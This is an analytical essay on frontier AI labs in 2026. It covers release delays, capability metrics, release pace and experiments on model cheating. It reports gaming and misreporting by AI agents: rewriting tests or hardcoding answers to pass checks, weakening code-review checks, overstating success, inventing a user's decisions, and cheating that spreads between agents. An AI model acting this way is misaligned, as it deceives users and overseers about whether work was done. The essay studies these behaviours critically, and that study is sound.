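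A company can also have several reasons at once for holding back a model. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and Axios described them as trying to reassure both investors and governments. A limited release might do both.

Few outsiders can collect the evidence in the table. California requires frontier developers to report on the risks of using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but Delaney and colleagues note that the law leaves companies much discretion about what to include. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines one American framework under which regulators could request a company's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and a model used only internally gives them no signal.

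OpenAI has since let in "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. An assessor might learn from those messages whether a delay began because of a failed safety test or the cost of computing. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

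### What a delay does to confidence

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can help assess what a delay shows about a company's methods and about its motives. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an observer puts the chance that a company's control methods are adequate for its newest model at 50%, and the company then delays the model. Suppose also that companies with adequate methods delay a model 30% of the time, for reasons such as cost or fear of misuse, and that companies with inadequate methods delay one 60% of the time.

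If 200 companies were in this position, 100 with adequate methods and 100 without, 30 of the first group and 60 of the second would delay. Companies with adequate methods would therefore account for 30 of the 90 delays, or 33%. The observer's confidence that the company's methods are adequate should fall from 50% to 33%.

The observer can also ask whether the company is willing to make sacrifices for safety, again starting at 50%. Suppose a willing company delays with probability 0.6 and an unwilling one with probability 0.1. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 60 willing ones and 10 unwilling ones would delay. If the company delays, the observer's confidence that it is willing should therefore rise from 50% to 60 out of 70, or about 86%.

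The general rule is:

odds after the delay = odds before × (probability of a delay if the claim is true ÷ probability of a delay if it is false)

Starting from even odds, the delay changes the odds that the methods are adequate to 0.3/0.6, or one to two, and the odds that the company is willing to delay to 0.6/0.1, or six to one. The same delay can therefore raise confidence in the company and lower confidence in its methods.

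Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If everyone knew that a model was delayed because of its running cost, and that cost had nothing to do with control, the ratio would be 1 and the observer's confidence in the methods would stay at 50%.

The figure for unwilling companies is low, at 0.1, because a delay can lose customers to less cautious competitors, a risk Bengio and colleagues also note. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI said that its own pause hurt its competitive position and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

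An observer who already knows something about a company's willingness to delay a model should take that into account when interpreting its decisions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful company delays with probability 0.9 when its methods are inadequate and 0.3 when they are adequate. A careless company delays with probability 0.1 in either case, for commercial reasons. If the observer starts out 50% confident that the careful company's methods are adequate, a delay lowers that confidence to 25% and a release raises it to 88%. For the careless company, confidence stays at 50% after either decision.

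The best version of the reassuring argument is that when a company with a record of stopping for good reasons releases a model, the release is evidence that the model is under control. But the 88% depends on the company noticing nearly all of its failures. If its tests missed more of them, and it delayed only half the time when its methods were inadequate, a release would raise confidence to just 58%.

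Companies also differ in how much evidence they demand. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic had concluded that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause unnecessary. The difference between their decisions cannot alone show whether Anthropic had better methods or a lower standard.

### What a delay does achieve

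Defenders of the companies can fairly object to the assumption that poor methods make a delay more likely. A company with poor methods may also have poor tests, and so find no reason to delay. If such companies delayed with probability 0.2, and companies with adequate methods with probability 0.3, a delay would raise confidence that a company's methods are adequate from 50% to 60%. A delay does show that some test worked, which matters because testing is part of observing a model.

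The test also showed that the developers had failed to get the behaviour they wanted. A delay can therefore be evidence that a company can observe its model's behaviour but has trouble directing it. When OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, the researcher Fazl Barez said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that it was "great news" that companies would stop a release over safety tests. He also warned that tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests.

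A delay also gives researchers more time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). One possible milestone is a better replacement for chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The proposal did not specify the milestone or who would verify it.

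The value of a delay depends on how people use the time. OpenAI used its summer pause partly to improve control by tightening its sandboxes and model permissions. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, recommended through the Science Media Centre that companies slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. That works if the research concerns control, but research on new capabilities would use up the extra time.

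### Control that customers pay for

The most hopeful reply draws on Rinehart's argument that the pressure to sell models also funds alignment. This could be true even if no company is delaying anything. Commercial and safety work overlap in more than training models to follow instructions. For example, examining a model's internal workings can help engineers find the cause of a bug, which is useful to both businesses and safety researchers.

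Reward hacking is another example. A model reward hacks when it earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task, such as by altering a test so that faulty code passes. The online essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* concedes that AI companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of reward hacking because it makes their models less useful.

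Some safety researchers play down the difference between making models useful now and preventing disasters later. Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, worried that companies might use alignment to make their models extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that annoyed users would then turn against alignment. Stephen Casper shared this concern but rejected the idea that work on catastrophic risks is separate from near-term applications.

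However, the incentive to spend on safety depends on who benefits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. Companies that train frontier models are often in the supplier's position, and they are the ones that can change a model's behavior at its source.

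Customers also cannot tell a thorough repair from a superficial one. If they complain that an agent cheats, the developer might find out why and remove the tendency, or train the agent until it stops cheating in the ways customers notice. Both would stop the complaints, and the superficial repair would probably be quicker. The essay on reward hacking raises a similar worry, that researchers at one or more companies could settle for quick fixes with poor long-term safety. Commercial incentives therefore do little to prevent failures that tests miss and customers never see.

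They are also weak against failures that appear only in more capable models, because nobody is losing money from those failures yet. A method that works well today may depend on people being able to understand the model's work. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety schemes would then "go out the window". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but the evidence on whether they cheat more often was mixed.

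A company that plans to sell next year's model has a commercial reason to prevent next year's failures, but it can only prepare for failures it foresees. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to making arguments for AI safety as rigorous as those in aviation. Demand for reliable models has been strong for years, but a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said that the field still had no reliable way to align them, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

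Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes the company would find this out and then stop. A costly delay is good evidence that a company is willing to stop. But to find out that it can no longer build AI safely, the company needs tests that still work on its newest model, and a company whose tests had stopped working might delay fewer models.

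## Measurements of capability growth and release speed

When a company's tests stop working, how long it has to build better ones depends on how fast its models improve. Researchers measure that improvement by combining test scores, estimating the length of the tasks a model can finish, and checking how well a model predicts text. Release dates are easier to collect but are a cruder measure.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

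A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. The research group Epoch AI combines nearly 40 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score.

The models have not all taken the same tests, so Epoch cannot simply average their results. It estimates how hard each test is from the models that took several of them. If every model that took both a school mathematics test and a research mathematics test did worse on the second, then 40% on the second may count for more than 80% on the first. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

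To measure speed, Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. The line for older models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. The line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, runs from September 2024 to June 2026 and rises 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the models by date instead and found similar rates of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

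Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record of 169 about two months earlier. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes roughly four months, so the record rose about twice that fast.

That may not be a lasting change of pace. Epoch had extended its line past June and projected that a record-setting model on 12 November would score about 168, with a 90% chance of falling between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. That could be luck, although GPT-6 Astra was also above the line. The comparison with 174 is approximate because Epoch based its projection on data collected by 1 September and the index has changed since. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points, and on 4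 November it changed its statistical method, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

A harder problem for any index of this kind is that models approach the maximum score on existing tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. A better model could hardly score higher on either. Epoch can keep the index useful only if someone writes harder tests for it to add.

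High scores also do not guarantee good work. On 17 November Epoch AI published the results of a test in which it gave six models real tasks from its office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its index.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by how long they take people. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people attempted a set of software tasks, with extra pay for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one person needed one hour and another needed four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

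METR then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, but it will still fail many shorter tasks.

The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. METR found that it doubled about every seven months over that period. Epoch AI found that this growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, at about the same time as growth in its own index. The agreement between the two measures is some evidence that the speed-up was real.

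The trend rests on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. A company could gain a lot on the chart by getting good at a handful of them. METR (2026) has since introduced a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, though those margins were wide.

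By the summer of 2026, METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated. Buntz (2026) reports three estimates of Sol's horizon in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. The horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its standard rule, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

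The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of between four and five doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is more than two and a half years of progress, and it depends entirely on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research work, and that it could not fully automate AI research. But capability measures that rely on models doing tasks honestly become less reliable when models cheat, so poor control can also make progress harder to measure.

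### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that does not use tasks. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, which laboratories usually keep secret. He wants developers to use such figures, along with other measurements, to set the shared limits he has proposed.

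A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have surprises of 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and a log-perplexity of about 1.03. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

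OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own internal computer code, which it keeps out of training. Its figures look like this, with the second column converting each score into the probability that the model typically gives the correct token (a geometric mean):

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
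| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects new abilities |

Small differences in score correspond to very large differences in ability. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He does not know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70 either, and according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he warned that OpenAI may not be testing for it. So a limit based on this score would restrict how far pretraining goes without identifying the danger.

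Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of the measure, which are quoted in Mint's *Explained*. The most serious is that it misses progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its text prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that OpenAI's own figures put GPT-4, from 2023, close to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on this measure. On the Epoch index, the two models are 27 points apart, or nearly two years of progress at the current rate. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no more than slightly below GPT-4's log-perplexity, they could still have built most of what they built over the next two and a half years.

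The second weakness is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because the companies train and test their models on different data. They also cut text into tokens differently, which *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, tries to correct for. Two models might predict the same page equally well, each with a total surprise of 200. If one model's tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text) divides the page into 250 tokens, that model's log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other's divides it into 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0, and it looks much worse.

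Microsoft has shown one way around this. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores can be compared because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Suleyman suggested that other companies might have to report surprise per byte of text, which does not depend on how a tokenizer divides it. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, though he noted that Anthropic's recent share sale limits what it can safely disclose until 14 December.

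Third, predicting text is not a goal in itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model does not always get the better perplexity score. Suppose two models answer ten two-choice questions. Model A assigns the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions but only 0.001% on the tenth. Model B assigns it 60% on seven questions and 40% on the other three. Model A gets nine right and Model B seven, yet A's log-perplexity is worse, at 1.16 compared with 0.63, because a confident mistake raises the score so much. Averaging over a very large amount of text makes such a reversal less likely, but the example shows why a small difference between two models may mean little.

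The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so even an ideal model could not reach 0. If the floor were 0.6, an improvement from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove about 15% of the avoidable surprise, while an equal improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove almost 40%. Progress could therefore look slower on the chart while becoming more important.

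Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though he adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He instead questions Pachocki's belief that better prediction is the main cause of better models. Many things improved at once between GPT-3.5 and the 2026 models, including chips, reasoning methods and the tools that models use, so a chart of one of them cannot show how much it contributed.

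Log-perplexity still has the advantage that a company can calculate it in the same way for any model, year after year. A benchmark, by contrast, stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, and a time horizon needs ever longer tasks that people must first complete. Ajeya Cotra of METR called log-perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. It would probably work best alongside a test of finished models, since the two would catch different kinds of progress. But PYMNTS pointed out in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date for one.

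### How often companies release models

The table lists the main releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026, leaving out the smallest and cheapest models. "New generation" means a new whole version number, such as GPT-6, and "update" means a smaller change in the version number. The dates up to August come from Epoch AI. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from the newsletter Latent Space, which covered the launch that day, and the date for Fable 5.2 comes from Online Tech Tips' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

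| Company | Model | Date in 2026 | Days since previous entry | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 56 | Update |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 | Update |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 | Update |
| | GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 | Update |
| | GPT-6 Astra | About 3 September | About 56 | New generation |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | About 70 | Update |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 73 | Update |
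| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 12 | Update |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 58 | Update |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 | Update |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 | New generation |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 | New generation |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 | New generation |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 108, with Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in between | Update |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 64 | Update |
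| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 89 | Update |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 63 | Update |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 23 | Update |
| | Gemini 4 | By late October | Under 80 | New generation |

The first entry for each company counts from its last main release of 2025. Between February and November, Anthropic released something roughly once a month and OpenAI roughly once every eight weeks.

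New model generations are much rarer. OpenAI took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 392 to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic took 448 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 and 428 to get from Opus 4 to Opus 5. Counting only new generations, OpenAI sped up dramatically and Anthropic hardly at all.

However, model names are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161. OpenAI gained those 11 points, more than nine months of progress at the usual rate, through updates alone. It described Sol as "a step function better" than GPT-5.5. A company can also split one large improvement into several small releases, which would make it seem to be progressing faster without changing how quickly its models improve.

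A fairer use of the dates is to measure how long each record on the index lasted. By Epoch AI's scores, no model beat GPT-4 for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February and June 2026, new records came 28, 49 and 47 days apart. Customers, regulators and outside testers now have weeks to examine the best model before a better one replaces it.

A single release date can also obscure a staged or interrupted launch. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June, and thezvi reports in *GPT-5.6* that the White House had to approve each user. Everyone else got access 13 days later. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later on the orders of the US government, after officials learned of a way around its safeguards. It was still unavailable on 26 June, but Anthropic later restored it. The table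 also omits GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back.

### Time for testing

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

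Companies have changed their procedures since those reports, but the 2026 release dates make a return to six-month tests look unlikely. OpenAI gave its first outside users GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so a six-month test of the finished model would have had to start in December 2025, before GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 had come out. Developers can test early versions while training continues, and one model's tests can be useful for the next. Still, they cannot spend six months studying a finished model if they release it two months after the previous one.

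The number of days a company spends testing is only a rough measure of how well it tests. Automated tests can run thousands of trials overnight, and METR's attempt to measure Sol failed because the model cheated, which more time might not have fixed. Time matters more for finding problems that nobody has thought to test for. These tend to appear when people use a model at length, as the GPT-4 tester's account suggests.

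Companies get some of that experience by using models themselves before release, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview for at least six weeks. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-5.6 heavily during internal testing. thezvi, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, quotes the company as saying that the average researcher's daily output from the model was more than twice the highest level for GPT-5.5. Such use can reveal problems before customers encounter them, but it also means that the model is already helping to build its successors before testing is finished.

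### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI is now speeding up AI research, future progress will be faster than past trends suggest. Leading companies have published very large figures for their staff's use of AI, but they disagree about how this has affected the pace of progress.

Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's research note *When AI Builds Itself*, which fasterplease cites in *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that goes to AI coding assistants grew 100-fold in the six months before GPT-5.6's release. OpenAI cautions that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

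Caution is warranted because coding is only one part of research. Suppose researchers spend 30% of a project writing code and the rest choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes 70% + 30%/8, or about 74%, of its former time, so the researchers work about 36% faster overall. Even infinitely fast coding would speed them up by only 43% unless AI also helped with the other 70%.

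Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

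The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Recursive self-improvement means AI that helps to build its successors.

The two statements can both be true. If each further gain takes more work than the last, AI could be doing a large share of the work needed to keep progress at its earlier rate. Removing the AI would then slow the company down, even though adding it has not raised that rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more frequent releases in mind, which would not show up in a steady index. Or the situation may have changed between the two statements. An interview is not enough to determine which explanation is right, and the October finding deserves more weight for the period it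 covers because it rests on measurements.

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's Pachocki says the company's log-perplexity began to improve much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing and only partly because of automation. He also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and he thinks it could help produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He draws an analogy with mathematics, where OpenAI's models went quickly from little success to a series of important results. Amodei, by contrast, already attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI.

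More computing power is a good alternative explanation for most of these gains. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Companies that buy that much more computing power should expect better models even if AI contributes nothing to the research. A company could separate the two causes by giving some research teams AI help and others none, with the same computing budget, and comparing their results. Public benchmarks cannot separate them because they measure only a model's performance.

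AI has done AI research itself in small cases. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, gave an AI agent his Nanochat model, and the agent cut the model's training time by 18% without his help. Nanochat is a basic model, though, and a frontier model that its developers have already spent months tuning would probably offer fewer easy savings.

AI has clearly changed how researchers work, but it probably had only a modest effect on the overall pace of progress until at least the middle of 2026. The index rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, while the use of AI in research grew enormously. The two records since then are above that line. They could reflect the start of an AI-driven acceleration, larger budgets, or ordinary variation, and a few more releases should make it easier to tell which.

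### What speed leaves out

All of these measurements track AI's progress and none tracks people's ability to control it, so they cannot show on their own that people are losing control. Some advances improve both capability and control. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it came out, was also better than earlier ones at understanding what users intend and at restraining its own behaviour. Capability scores cannot verify that claim, which requires tests of how the model behaves.

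Pachocki forecasts that AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that this work will speed up as much as pretraining could. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models learn to recognise tests. If he is right, rapid progress is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to fix problems. The rates in this section are therefore most relevant to the claim that there is too little time, but they cannot settle it, because nobody knows how long the fixes would take.

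Published measurements also leave out models that companies have not released. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5 because the company did not make it public. Fable 5 was public but still hard to test, because its safeguards passed some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of the tasks that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it before launch, so its score partly measured a different model.

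The size of this distortion depends on the delay between internal use and release. If every company released its best model six weeks after its staff began to use it, the public record would trail the real frontier by less than 2 points on the Epoch index. If a company kept its best model to itself for a year, the gap would be about 14 points, which is more than OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's published curve already includes an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 does. If companies became more cautious about releases but kept training at the same speed, progress would look slower to outsiders.

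## Experiments on whether models do what they are told

To test directly whether a model follows instructions, researchers usually give it a task, forbid a shortcut but leave it available, and count how often the model takes it. These experiments mostly show how well people can direct a model, and much less about whether anyone could stop or correct it.

### How often models cheat when they can

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. For the one that measures reward hacking, Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios in which they could get a good result without doing the work, and recorded how often they cheated. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates below, and the last column converts them to cheats per million runs.

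| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Cheats in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 628,000 |

Gray Swan also does private work for AI laboratories, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with some of the companies it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and releases the results so that others can check them.

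In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. A rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cheats in a million chances. If an agent with that rate met ten chances a day, each independent of the others, it would cheat at least once on about 8% of days.

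But Gray Swan chose scenarios that make cheating possible, and many ordinary jobs offer no opportunity to cheat, so 8,000 is not a forecast of what GPT-6.2 Astra would do in a million ordinary jobs. If only one job in 50 contained a comparable opportunity, the figure would be 160 per million. A long job might contain several, which would raise the figure. Nobody has measured how common such opportunities are.

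An average over 25 scenarios also hides differences between them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and so would a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs of every scenario. The harm from the first model would depend on the customer's work, ranging from almost none if the work never resembled that one scenario to serious if it always did.

Other tests find different levels of cheating in the same model. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. It was still the most honest model tested, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok reached 78%. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman tested 13 models and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. Thaman also found that models that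 behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions, as Rogero notes.

These percentages therefore mean little outside the test that produced them, but comparisons within one test are more informative. A difference as large as 4.1% against 62.8% on the same scenarios can't be luck. It suggests that a developer's training choices matter a great deal, and that some companies direct their models much better than others.

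Even so, success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on another. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material a model reads. Only 2.3% of these attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against an Nvidia model. A buyer would get a poor impression of Google from Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate alone, but a very good one from Argon's resistance to attack alone.

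In 2025, METR tested whether instructions would stop agents from cheating, in a trial that Rogero reproduces. Agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions, and in 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when it added that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem effectively. Newer models may respond better, but a manager would be unwise to rely on such instructions.

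### Cheating in ordinary work

The research group Transluce studied real use rather than artificial scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. One model judged each session against a written rubric, and another challenged every verdict of severe misbehaviour.

In a public collection of sessions that supplied much of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of the agent weakening checks on its work without permission, for instance by adding code to a project's main version. A severe case of the agent overstating its success appeared in 1.8%, and some sessions may have contained both. One agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool and received only blank replies. It then wrote a file of decisions the user had supposedly made.

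Nearly half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from a single user, whose projects had unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. Without that user, the rate would be about 1%. The rate would probably be higher if more people set such rules, because agents would then have more required reviews to evade.

These percentages can't be ranked with Gray Swan's, because a session may contain dozens of chances to misbehave or none, and most of these sessions took place months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. They do show that the problem also occurs outside contrived tests.

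Anthropic (2026), by contrast, ran simulations with models from six developers to look for serious misbehaviour. This is a good way to learn what can go wrong, but it can't show how often it does, because the researchers keep searching until they find something.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered them, fixing the design, sample size and main comparisons in advance so that nobody could pick out the flattering results afterwards.

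Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade using any trick to pass it. An agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read what their colleagues had submitted, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

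Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that seeing a cheat gives other agents a working method, and that the "accepted" label adds permission. Warnings from honest agents helped a great deal if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

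Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for about four-fifths of the agents. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks would start in a real company. They also don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Claude models don't all behave this way, though. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

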